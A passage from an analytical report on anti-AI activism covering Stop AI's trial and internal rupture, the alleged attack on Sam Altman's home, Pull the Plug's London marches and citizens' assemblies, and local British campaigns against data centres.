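Her punishment was light compared with those in other recent protest cases. That August, seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in a 2024 protest about Gaza received 30 days and a $1,000 fine, according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (2026). In England, the two women who threw soup at *Sunflowers* received far longer terms. The threat of years in prison wore down Just Stop Oil, and Stop AI therefore does not yet know whether its own members would keep volunteering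 if they faced the same threat.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thought the trial was farcical. He wrote that Kaufmyn, aged 69, was going to jail for a non-violent protest while the heads of AI companies, who say their products may cause extinction, stayed free. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026) quotes Tegmark while defending Kaufmyn and adds that many people think she did what every citizen should do.

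Tegmark's complaint is really about the law, which forbids chaining someone else's door but not building AGI. It is a decent argument for new legislation, but it gave the jury no reason to acquit, because the companies' behaviour doesn't make chaining their doors any more likely to prevent extinction.

### The rupture of November 2025

About two weeks after the theatre stunt, Stop AI nearly fell apart. Most public information about the quarrel comes from the group and its members. They say Kirchner, who was 27, disagreed with them about the messaging for a protest and tried to get hold of the group's money. When Matthew Hall, its recently elected leader, refused, Kirchner allegedly attacked him.

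In a statement quoted by Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, Stop AI said Kirchner had made remarks "renouncing nonviolence". Hall feared that he might obtain a weapon and use it on AI company employees. (Transformer reported that the victim had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons, which is a stronger claim than the one in the passage Wilkins quotes.)

Stop AI expelled Kirchner and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Just before four in the morning on Friday 21 November, he posted on X that he was no longer part of the group. Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to Goldman, people had called the police to say he was threatening to go to several of the offices and "murder people". *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a repost of a *Wired* article, reports that the company told staff to take off their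 badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo.

Members found Kirchner's flat in West Oakland empty. They also learned that the city's police had issued an internal alert describing him as armed and dangerous, Futurism reported, drawing on an article in *The Atlantic*. No attack followed. He was still missing in July 2026, so nobody has heard his side of the story. Kaufmyn said he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders". At the press conference before her trial, she begged him on the livestream to get in touch.

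Stop AI had promised in its proposal never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who did. If its account is true, it kept that promise even though it was painful, by reporting a founder to the police and to the companies it was campaigning against. The warning also hurt the group by linking its name to a murder threat in the national press. PauseAI's leaders could reasonably feel that refusing to work with Stop AI had spared them the same headlines, although their quarrel with Kirchner had been about law-breaking, not violence.

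### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, is accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. He also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where the court will decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. New details about his mental health also emerged that day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

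Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he joined its Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he introduced himself on its forum several months before the attack and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he posted nothing more.

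Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore stressed that he had never held any role and that he had posted on PauseAI's public, global server, which is separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. She felt her group was "being really smeared" by the connection. Nothing reported so far suggests that anyone in either group knew of a plan or encouraged one.

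What the forums could have done about him matters more than whether he counted as a member. A stranger's question about the rules is much weaker evidence of danger than what Stop AI says it knew about Kirchner, who was allegedly already violent and had a particular company in mind. Calling the police about the question alone would have been odd, but moderators could have asked him what he meant, since a ban keeps violent talk off a forum without changing the mind of the person who wanted to talk that way.

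### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping together groups that try to eradicate technology by violence and groups that campaign for regulation or a pause. He told Goldman that the two are clearly different.

PauseAI is on the peaceful side of Lubrano's distinction in both its methods and its aims. Stop AI is harder to place because it rejects violence, but its proposal, if followed literally, would abolish most software that has learned from data, which is closer to what the extremists want. The distinction still holds for Stop AI if it rests on methods, which are what the police and the public most need to know about.

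Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the peaceful groups share the blame, though she does not accuse them of advocating violence. She argues that repeatedly insisting that extinction is imminent can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", and that the lockdown at OpenAI was a warning. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* made much the same argument after Kirchner disappeared.

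The reasoning she fears is presumably that if AI will almost certainly kill everyone within a few years, hurting a few executives to stop it can seem a much smaller harm. In a necessity defence, a jury weighs harms in a similar way, but the law adds conditions about emergencies and alternatives. In its proposal, Stop AI argues that criminal records won't matter if everyone is dead, and tells readers to do everything possible "short of violence". It rules out violence largely for a practical reason, citing Chenoweth's finding that non-violent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. A desperate person who has given up on peaceful protest might not care about that average, and would find it harder to argue away a plain statement that attacking people is wrong.

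Violent talk has also come from outside Stop AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, the podcaster John Sherman, after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risk from AI. In 2025 the scholar Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, warned that people in the AI safety community might begin to discuss targeted killings, and blamed this mostly on Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Torres supported Stop AI at the time. OpenAI's staff were soon hiding from the group's founder, Kirchner, and Torres joined the group in denouncing his alleged actions.

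There are good replies to Weiss-Blatt. A warning can be true even if it frightens someone into doing something terrible, and campaigners who believe that extinction is a real possibility cannot reasonably be expected to keep quiet about it. The heads of AI companies have used very similar language, so silencing the protesters would not remove it from public life. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, argued after the attack that peaceful organising had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

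Lubrano also argued that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, objected to how employers were introducing machines and turned to violence when nobody listened. He thought it wrong to blame the attack on the mere existence of protest groups.

Sizemore's theory fits Moreno-Gama imperfectly. He had found two peaceful groups and, if the accusation is true, neither gave him enough to do. But two alleged cases among the many thousands of people who have heard these warnings can't show that the warnings caused them, or that the groups held anyone else back. Weiss-Blatt's argument about exaggeration is stronger. Someone who puts the risk at 99% may think they have nothing left to lose by throwing a petrol bomb, whereas someone who puts it at 10% still has a future to lose. Campaigners can describe a serious danger without claiming a near-certainty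 that most experts reject.

### After the trial

By late summer 2026 Stop AI was still small and loosely organised. Its press conferences drew about 20 people, and Gazetteer SF found that its organisers were hard to reach and that it had little online presence. Its membership was also unclear. Stop AI wrote in April that Kirchner and Reichstadter had been removed in 2025, but Reichstadter spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Nobody seems to have measured whether Stop AI has helped or harmed PauseAI's standing, as researchers did for Just Stop Oil's effect on Friends of the Earth.

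The conviction has pushed Stop AI towards ordinary politics. A court order now bars Kaufmyn from going near OpenAI's headquarters, though she and her fellow organisers had begun demonstrating outside City Hall before it was issued. She hopes to win over San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators, starting with their president, Rafael Mandelman, who once came to her divorce party. Supervisors can't ban AGI, but a resolution from the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are based would achieve more than any of the blockades has.

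Members have also joined other people's demonstrations, such as the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026. On 14 November campaigners marched in San Francisco and other cities. One of the organisers, Derek Allen, had a background in direct action. A July 2025 press release from Stop AI (2025) lists Allen as a co-founder alongside Kirchner and Reichstadter. Just Stop Oil's organisers had similarly taken their contacts and experience into new campaigns. A march is far easier to join than a blockade because participants don't have to be willing to go to jail.

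## Pull the Plug: climate organisers and the March Against the Machines

Pull the Plug is a British group that wants the public, rather than a few American companies, to decide how the country uses AI. It is the clearest case of climate activists bringing their methods to AI protest. An experienced climate organiser helped found it, and a group from Just Stop Oil's network ran part of its first march. Other similarities to climate protests, such as giant puppets, are much weaker evidence of this influence.

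### Founders, demand and money

According to Transformer, Frieda Lurken, who had co-founded Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film as a story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. The group says it was started by "a small group of ordinary people". In early 2026 its website named nobody, and several people in AI safety complained that they couldn't tell who ran it. The site now introduces five team members by first name, including Harry, presumably Atkinson, who works on media, but not Lurken.

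Pull the Plug's main demand, for citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions the government must carry out, closely follows Extinction Rebellion's. In *Different groups and organisations doing deliberative democracy* (2024), Extinction Rebellion UK asks the government to commission "and be led by" a UK-wide citizens' assembly on climate and ecological justice.

Campaigners have reasons to insist that an assembly's decisions be binding. In 2019 six House of Commons committees commissioned a climate assembly, whose 108 members met and reported the following year, but ministers were free to ignore their advice. In France, Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a similar convention's proposals "without a filter" and then weakened or dropped many of them. Transformer notes that earlier movements have rarely made much progress with this demand and expects it to be hard to win in a country without even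 basic AI regulation. Pull the Plug says it will set up an assembly itself if ministers refuse. That assembly could produce useful recommendations, but they wouldn't be binding.

Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent, which is a weaker commitment than PauseAI's. PauseAI's sign-up page for the February march described the event as "nonviolent, legal, and liaised with the police". Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil were also non-violent, but their supporters broke the law hundreds of times. Pull the Plug's sign-up form for its December march lets volunteers tick "Action Planning" or "Action Taking". In climate groups an "action" often means a blockade, but nothing Pull the Plug has done so far suggests that it wants its supporters arrested.

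The organisation is still small, with a London group that meets in person, a campaign in universities, and a team member in Scotland who helps campaign there. Another team member, Zainab, develops training for people who want to take part and looks for ways to support existing campaigns against data centres. Pull the Plug and PauseAI tried to start a joint chapter in Oxford. PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* invited residents to a Quaker meeting house for tea, snacks and a talk with national organisers from both groups.

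The group gets its money from memberships, foundations and individual donors, and also runs a crowdfunding page. Its team page doesn't name the foundations. If one of them also paid for climate protests, as the Climate Emergency Fund paid for Just Stop Oil's, that would be another link between the movements.

### King's Cross, 28 February 2026

Pull the Plug and PauseAI UK organised the first March Against the Machines with Assemble and several smaller groups. It started at noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road, then stopped at the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. The march briefly held up traffic on a main road.

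The host, Lydia, warmed up the crowd at each stop. Outside Meta she asked whether people trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" to each question. Evans (2026) recounts in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile column in The Spectator, that she congratulated them on joining "the largest anti-robot march ever" and promised a hot meal afterwards.

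PauseAI's speakers talked mainly about future dangers. Irina Tavera, its organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the arrival of nuclear weapons, which she thought showed that countries need to cooperate. Maxime Fournes had quit the AI industry after 12 years. According to Real Media, a campaigning news site that sympathised with the march, he was encouraging whistleblowers and wanted the public to see working in AI as antisocial. That view is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's claim that many of its members work in AI development.

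Other speakers had different targets. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London, had won a £1.5 billion class action against Apple on behalf of 36 million App Store customers. Kent wanted regulators to audit algorithms and impose real penalties, but hardly mentioned AI. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, talked about electricity. He said developers had asked for 50 gigawatts to power 140 new data centres, when the whole country's demand had peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day that February. The data centres will probably use less than that, because developers tend to request more grid capacity than they need.

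The crowd was just as mixed. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed at how fast they were improving. Many people mentioned data centres and water.

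The main groups wanted different things from different people:

| Group | What it campaigns for | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK | A public statement from every AI company's chief executive supporting a pause "in principle", as a step towards a treaty | The executives, then many governments |
| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies on AI, with public funding and binding decisions | The British government and Parliament |
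| Assemble | A House of the People, chosen by lottery, in place of the House of Lords | Parliament |
| Mad Youth Organise | A tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes | The British government and Parliament |

PauseAI's demand was stricter than the one Michaël Trazzi had made outside DeepMind. It asked executives to promise to support a pause if every other company and country stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked on all of them. Trazzi had left the problem of cheating for later. Auditors address that problem, but requiring them also gives a reluctant executive another condition to wait for.

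### The assembly in the church

The march ended at St George the Martyr, a church in Bloomsbury, where people sat in small groups at about a dozen tables. A facilitator at each table asked the group what worried them about AI and what they thought the answer was. Each group then chose somebody to report to the room, and one person summarised all the reports at the end.

Real Media reported that Assemble organised this people's assembly. By July 2025, some 1,500 people had already taken part in Assemble's local assemblies over two years, and around 100 had just spent three days in London at its House of the People, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). When Assemble launched the House in 2024, it condensed the conclusions of local assemblies around the country into five priorities. The facilitators in Bloomsbury similarly condensed the tables' reports in an afternoon.

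In 2024, The Canary identified Assemble as a member of Umbrella, alongside Just Stop Oil. The *Assemble Report* (2026) from CGHR, a human rights centre at the University of Cambridge, lists Roger Hallam as a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, Just Stop Oil and Assemble. Transformer, Real Media and the Extinction Rebellion volunteer who wrote about the march don't mention Hallam, so he may have had no part in it. The case for diffusion doesn't depend on him, because an organisation from Just Stop Oil's network held the kind of meeting it had been holding for two years, this time about AI.

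PauseAI's press release called the meeting a "citizens' assembly-style gathering", which is misleading because the participants had not been chosen by lot. Extinction Rebellion uses people's assemblies for quick decisions within the movement. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Community Assemblies*, a guide for organisers, describes a separate kind of open meeting for local residents and warns against confusing the two with each other or with a citizens' assembly. The Bloomsbury meeting was closest to a people's assembly, because the participants worked on a strategy that Pull the Plug would promote in the following months.

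At least one participant hadn't understood this and thought the summary might go to some level of government. Half of that person's table worried mostly about extinction and half mostly about other things. Another table could agree only that users should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. In the final summary, extinction came first in a long list.

This was a poor way to make policy, but it may have helped keep people involved. If McAdam was right that personal ties are important, someone who has spent an hour eating and arguing with five strangers is more likely to come back than someone who goes home after the last speech.

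### Separate sign-ups and mutual misgivings

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, expected some of his own side to object to the partnership. Before the march he wrote that, in his experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety like broad coalition protests in theory but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but he kept the two groups' brands distinct so that PauseAI's message would stay focused on future AI.

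PauseAI therefore had its own sign-up page, with its own demand. Someone could have signed up there or on Pull the Plug's page without learning what the other group wanted. An early version of PauseAI's page, from PauseAI UK, advertised an "AI Safety March". PauseAI later adopted the joint name, March Against the Machines, but Miller went back to "March for AI Safety" in his review of the year. Pull the Plug's February sign-up form mentioned neither PauseAI nor a pause. In it, Pull the Plug described lives "stripped of creativity, security, connection, and a livable future" and asked for citizens' assemblies.

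The replies to Miller confirmed his point about misgivings. One person doubted that most people in AI safety favour such coalitions and worried about "conflationary alliances", whose members use the same words but mean different things. Another thought the real difficulty was getting people to understand that companies are trying to build systems far more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control them. He thought talk of present harms mostly distracts from this. He would have felt differently if there were already a helpful, politically realistic policy that just needed more supporters. But he thought the policies that would help, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the chips used for AI, had no chance unless politicians first accepted how serious the danger is.

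This is a reasonable objection to mixing the two subjects in one speech, but a less convincing reason not to march together, because a marcher who came about copyright would otherwise probably not have heard anyone from PauseAI speak.

A third person thought binding assemblies would be a disaster because the public had been so wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Somebody replied that members of a citizens' assembly are paid for their time and hear from experts before they decide. That is a good answer for a real citizens' assembly, but not for an open meeting after a march.

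The march left people in both camps uncomfortable. One first-time protester, who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, thought most of the speeches were generic left-wing complaints about big technology companies, and particularly disliked a chant of "Techbros, back in the basement!" The protester might go to another PauseAI march, but probably not a joint one. PauseAI UK's members argued at length afterwards about whether to use the word "techbro". The blogger sayyesdono made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, having heard "a lot of AI hype" and too much talk of doom, and called this the worst possible basis for a popular front. These are only two people's views, but they suggest that neither camp dominated the speeches.

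In June Miller called the march a great success for coalition building and said the two groups had been represented in equal numbers, but nobody seems to have counted. One participant guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. The first-time protester thought about half the placards were PauseAI's and a third Pull the Plug's, but organisers hand placards to anyone who will carry them.

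### From the BBC to Downing Street, 5 December 2026

Pull the Plug aimed its second march at the government instead of the companies. The marchers set off from the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and finished at Downing Street. Police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a brief report on an AI news site. Mills names Extinction Rebellion as joint organiser, whereas Royle credits only Pull the Plug. Extinction Rebellion had at least sent a media volunteer in February, and if Mills is right, it had since become a full partner.

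Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. A delegation from Devon came by coach, and a speaker from the campaign group Nijjor Manush attacked plans for a data centre in Brick Lane. Thea, a student, talked about graduating into a stagnant economy with widespread unemployment. The extent of union involvement is less clear, because the sign-up form doesn't show whether any union sent members.

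Two of the people Mills names had backgrounds in established campaigning. Duncan McCann is head of tech at the Good Law Project, which brings legal cases for political causes. Daze Aghaji stood for the European Parliament in 2019 as a climate emergency candidate, so the organisers were not the only ones with ties to climate activism.

The tone was also more openly left-wing than PauseAI would have allowed. Tom, from Pull the Plug, told Socialist Worker that AI was "extractive capitalism at its worst". The group says it isn't anti-AI, which is consistent with Tom's view if its objection is to who owns the technology. But a Conservative who had signed PauseAI's letter to Demis Hassabis would have found it hard to join a march with that message.

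PauseAI had held its own march to Downing Street two weeks earlier. Neither Mills nor Royle lists PauseAI among the organisers in December, although Pull the Plug had invited "any and all organisations" with concerns about AI. The two groups had no public quarrel that would explain the separate dates. They may have planned separately, but firm allies would probably have marched on the same day.

### What came from the climate movement and what did not

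The people's assembly and the demand for binding citizens' assemblies are the best-documented borrowings, because shared people or organisations connect them to the climate groups. The evidence that the puppets, blocs and buses were also borrowed is much weaker.

Extinction Rebellion has used giant puppets, but so did opponents of the Vietnam War in the 1960s. Marchers have grouped themselves by trade, cause or identity for at least as long as trade unions have carried banners. Pull the Plug let supporters book buses to the December march and pay what they could, a generous version of what unions and peace groups have done for decades. Lurken may well have brought these ideas with her, but Atkinson could also have picked up any of them by going to a few demonstrations.

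The volunteer who wrote about the February march for Extinction Rebellion UK thought the march's message was close to Extinction Rebellion's three demands: tell the truth about the risks, act now to put safeguards in place, and decide together through bodies such as citizens' assemblies. The first two would suit almost any campaign about a danger, so they are weak evidence of influence. The volunteer also connected the vegan food and the discussion afterwards with Extinction Rebellion's practice of looking after its members. These comparisons are the interpretation of a sympathetic writer outside Pull the Plug, not evidence of how the organisers planned the day.

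Pull the Plug has left out most of the tactics that made Just Stop Oil famous. At its two marches, protesters did not glue themselves to anything, throw soup or try to fill the courts with defendants. The February march slowed traffic, but the police knew about it beforehand. The giant heads gave photographers a subject, as Just Stop Oil's soup-throwing did. Unlike the Van Gogh painting that Just Stop Oil targeted, the heads also showed whom the protest was about.

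The law is a likely reason for this caution, although Pull the Plug hasn't given it as one. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes Britain's tougher approach to protest partly to how successive governments reacted to Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and warns that vague definitions of disruption give the police broad discretion to intervene. Climate activists would have known this in late 2025, when Just Stop Oil protesters had recently been in prison.

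A closer model is Extinction Rebellion from the start of 2023, when it announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. That April it held four days of lawful protest around Parliament, with support from about 200 other organisations. Pull the Plug has done something similar on a much smaller scale, with a broad coalition, a march that families can join and an assembly where people can talk. It seems to have learned from both the climate movement's earlier successes and its retreat from disruption.

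### Is a broad coalition worth it?

Lurken told Transformer that both sides of the argument over extinction versus present harms had good points, and that they had to come together to have an impact. The February march gives her view some support, because it was several times larger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer and drew a different kind of person. The marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over military uses of AI hadn't been following it, although it had dominated the headlines that week.

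The autumn marches fit her argument less well. PauseAI drew its largest crowd in November with its own narrow demand, and the broader march in December seems to have been smaller. PauseAI had just had a surge of sign-ups, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two approaches. But it does show that PauseAI no longer needed a coalition to draw a large crowd. Miller had argued that a group focused on future AI could grow faster than one focused on existing harms, because every advance in the technology would bring it new recruits.

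A broad coalition can leave politicians unsure what it wants. After the February march, the groups asked the government to back binding citizens' assemblies and to support a global pause, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). A minister could please one partner by funding an assembly or joining talks about a pause, ignore the other demand, and still claim that the government had listened.

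Even "pause" meant different things to different marchers. PauseAI's version has no end date, because it depends on proof of safety. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that the marchers wanted a "pause long enough for people to decide together". A citizens' assembly could decide in a few months and vote to continue AI development. This is the kind of conflationary alliance that Miller's critic had worried about, and it could split as soon as the government offered one side what it wanted.

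The same volunteer described a friendly conversation with a lawyer who saw the march going by and asked what its demands were, then what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare and surveillance but began with data centres because they were easier to explain to a stranger. The lawyer admitted that he was worried about his own job. By her account, she told him her worries but didn't mention a policy he could ask his MP to support.

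Pull the Plug's demand became vaguer as its coalition grew. In February the group used its form to ask for citizens' assemblies, but in December it asked the government to "listen to the people and regulate AI", which a minister could claim to be doing already. The website still carried the original demand, but a supporter could sign up for the march without seeing it.

A broad coalition can still make specific demands. In 2005 several hundred British organisations campaigned together as Make Poverty History and agreed on three requests before a G8 summit: fairer trade, cancelled debts, and more and better aid. That July the G8 leaders agreed to cancel the debts of 18 poor countries. The leaders were also under other pressure to do this, but the campaigners had at least told them clearly what to do.

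The AI campaigns could look for a shared request of this kind. Autonomous weapons are one possibility, since unpublished Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer found that they are the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. Both Tavera and the Extinction Rebellion volunteer had thought of military uses. Another possibility is the liability law for which PauseAI UK began assembling a coalition in 2026. A parent worried about chatbots and a campaigner worried about extinction could ask the same MP to vote for it. But the law wouldn't stop a data centre or the race to build superintelligence, and both groups would still have to explain to their members why they had asked for so little.

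## Local campaigns against data centres in Britain

People who would not march about superintelligence will protest against a data centre near their homes. A data centre has a specific site and timetable, and a council or minister has to decide whether to allow it. Residents can object before that decision, and they can ask a judge to cancel the permission if the authority broke the law in granting it.

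Opponents of a data centre can show people drawings of the proposed building, whereas PauseAI's volunteers have to persuade strangers that a system nobody has built might kill everyone and that a treaty could prevent it. The drawbacks of a data centre also fall on a few thousand neighbours, many of whom already know one another. These neighbours have the kind of personal stake that PauseAI UK admires in the American sugar lobby and struggles to create.

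Many more of these disputes are likely, because the government thinks Britain will need about 6 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity by 2030. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts current capacity at about 2 GW, measured by the maximum power the sites can draw.

### The Xlinks plan near Great Torrington

Xlinks, an energy company, wants to build a 1.5 GW data campus and a 1.8 GW battery site in north Devon. They would cover about 344 hectares inside a Unesco biosphere reserve. Stan (2026), in *Council backed Devon AI datacentre before it went public*, reports a cost of up to £13.8 billion and a promise of 600 to 1,200 permanent jobs. The campus would have about three-quarters of the combined capacity of Britain's existing data centres.

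Opposition formed within days. A social media group gained more than 5,000 members in its first week, according to The Ecologist's *Campaigners battle 'monstrous megalith' AI centre* (2026). In late June 2026 more than 200 people packed Great Torrington Town Hall to question Simon Morrish of Xlinks. The local MP, Geoffrey Cox, chaired the meeting. When a resident asked everyone against the data centre to stand, almost the whole room did. More than 100 people came to the campaign's own first meeting, in the same hall at the end of the month.

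Matt Whittaker, the campaign's vice-chair, thought the campaign had less than six weeks to stop the project before it entered the planning system, but the public consultation planned for July was postponed until later in the year. FarmingUK's *£13bn Devon data centre plan delayed amid farmland concerns* (2026) reports that the delay followed growing concern about the scheme's scale and its effect on the countryside.

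Farmland was an early complaint in North Devon, as Case (2026) reported in the Farmers Weekly article *North Devon AI data centre plan sparks farmer concerns*. Whittaker blamed government policy as well as Xlinks. He argued that farmers now find it hard to pass land on within their families, so a developer's offer in return for signing a non-disclosure agreement looks like easy money. Other residents worried about noise, battery fires and the River Torridge.

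The most specific argument is now about water. Campaigners obtained a document with an estimate that the campus could use about 2.9 billion litres a year in severe heat and drought. That is roughly what 57,000 people use at home, in a district of about 68,000. Xlinks says the figure comes from an old design and that the campus would mainly reuse water and top it up with rain. But the figure was for a drought, when there is little rain to collect, though the plan might work well in a normal Devon winter. North Devon was still under a hosepipe ban in late September. Xlinks would answer residents better with a drought-year estimate for the new design than with a general promise.

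Campaigners got that document, and more damaging ones, through freedom of information requests. Torridge District Council and Xlinks were already talking privately in March 2025. The council wrote a letter of support the next month, before any environmental study and more than a year before the public heard of the plan. It said that early talks are standard and confidential, and do not imply approval. This reasonably defends the talks, but is less convincing as a defence of the letter. Emily Clark, of the Devon Datacentre and BESS action group, complained that the project had proceeded "almost exclusively in secret".

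A photograph in *Britain’s Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) shows residents protesting at a business centre in Bideford on 21 September. By then Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin, a Devon county councillor, had started a national petition to pause data centres and battery sites outside the government's AI growth zones, five areas where data centres get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. More than 36,000 people had signed by late September, but ministers had already rejected the pause. They said such projects faced enough planning and environmental checks, and that Britain needed batteries to clean up its electricity supply by 2030.

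The campaign did better with the council. In December, as 600 people protested outside, councillors voted 19 to seven to publicly withdraw the letter supporting an AI growth zone (Gussin, 2026, *Torridge council withdraws AI ‘support’ letter as 600 protest outside*). This was a considerable success for a group that had first met less than six months earlier.

The vote didn't stop the project because it was about a letter, not a planning application. Xlinks may also be able to proceed without the council's approval. Clark and colleagues explain that data centre developers can opt into the system for nationally significant infrastructure, in which a Secretary of State decides. If Xlinks did so, Torridge's councillors could object to the project but couldn't refuse permission.

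### The Truman Brewery scheme

Truman Estates wants to build a data centre at the old Truman Brewery in east London, on the site of a derelict beer store on Grey Eagle Street, just west of Brick Lane. The building would be about 29 metres high, employ 15 people and draw about 3 megawatts (MW), one five-hundredth of the figure for the Devon campus. Most of these details come from SmarterArticles' *Fifteen Jobs on Brick Lane* (2026), an unsigned blog post that draws on the government's decision letter.

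The data centre is one of about eight buildings in a redevelopment that the property press values at £500 million. The rest includes offices, shops, a supermarket and some homes. Opponents mostly ask what else could go on the land. The borough, Tower Hamlets, had 28,852 households waiting for social housing in July 2025. Hajera, from the Bengali and Bangladeshi group Nijjor Manush, told Royle that the scheme "threatens the very fabric of the area" and would speed up gentrification. *Data gentrification in Brick Lane and beyond* (Hudson and Phang Lee, 2026) treats the dispute as one about climate, housing and control of data.

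The housing argument is much stronger against the whole scheme than against the data centre, which would take up one small plot. Refusing only the data centre would have made room for few homes.

Nijjor Manush belongs to Save Brick Lane, a coalition of residents' groups that took a formal part in the public inquiry in October 2025, which allowed it to present evidence and question the developers' witnesses. The developers said the largest part of the scheme would create 1,495 jobs and add £130 million to the economy. Save Brick Lane pointed out that one of the developers' assessments listed only 95 expected jobs for local people, while another of their documents gave the figure as 305.

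Tower Hamlets council never formally refused the Brick Lane scheme, although *Ministers call in £500m Brick Lane data centre plan* (Eichler, 2026) describes ministers intervening after the council had rejected it. The developers applied in August 2024 and appealed because the council missed its legal deadline for a decision. Councillors then resolved in July 2025 that they would have refused the whole scheme. Their planning officers had recommended refusing only the data centre, because of its design, size and blank walls at street level.

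Ministers took over the decision during the inquiry. On 29 July 2026 Matthew Pennycook, the planning minister, approved the whole scheme on behalf of the housing secretary, Angela Rayner. Nijjor Manush was still campaigning against it in December. The council gave up its chance to make the first decision by missing the deadline, though the government might also have overruled a prompt refusal.

### From objection letters to the courts

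Most campaigns start with letters to the planning authority. Planners can consider noise, traffic, height or the loss of farmland, but they can't refuse a building because its owner is rich or because AI may put people out of work. The number of letters matters less than whether they raise valid planning reasons, so groups often coach residents on what to write. In England, authorities must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, which makes objections less likely to succeed.

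Campaigners can use public meetings to recruit people to write those letters and to show politicians how many voters care. Meetings can also bring campaigns together. In September up to 250 people from groups all over Scotland protested at the Scottish Parliament, up from 30 or 40 at their first protest, according to Socialist Worker's *Just Stop Oil returns, data centre campaign hots up* (2026).

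Campaigners next have to persuade councillors. Greenwich council opposed a data centre on the Charlton riverside, and a senior councillor called it "a nuisance" for present and future residents (Chamberlain, 2026, *‘No ifs, no buts’: Greenwich Council will oppose Charlton data centre*). Edinburgh councillors refused a data centre that the city's own planners had recommended, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network. Such a refusal is a victory for residents, but the developer can appeal and cite the planners' advice.

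After permission is granted, opponents can still apply for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the authority followed the law, not whether the data centre is a good idea. They normally have six weeks to apply. In *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*, a July 2026 announcement to investors, the property company Tritax Big Box REIT said it could go ahead in Slough now that the six-week period was over.

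The best-known legal win came in Buckinghamshire, where the council had refused a large data centre on a former landfill site at Iver, near the M25. In July 2025 ministers overruled the council and granted permission without requiring an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects that the public can comment on before a decision is made. Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, and Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, challenged the permission on this ground. Early in 2026 the government conceded that its decision not to require an assessment had been legally flawed and gave up the permission.

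The campaigners had to prove only that ministers had not properly established how much damage the data centre would do, not that the damage would be too great. That makes such cases easier to win, but the victories are less final, because the developer can carry out an assessment and apply again, and a minister who has read it can lawfully approve the project.

Foxglove and Global Action Plan are now using the same argument against Central Bedfordshire Council, which approved a very large Amazon data centre near Houghton Regis without an assessment. In *NEW CASE*, Foxglove's announcement of the challenge, McGregor (2026) says the site could use as much electricity in a year as York and North Yorkshire. Foxglove argues that the council acted unlawfully because it had no reliable figures for the site's power use, water use or carbon emissions. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces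 emissions challenge* (2026) also treats greenhouse gas emissions as central to the case.

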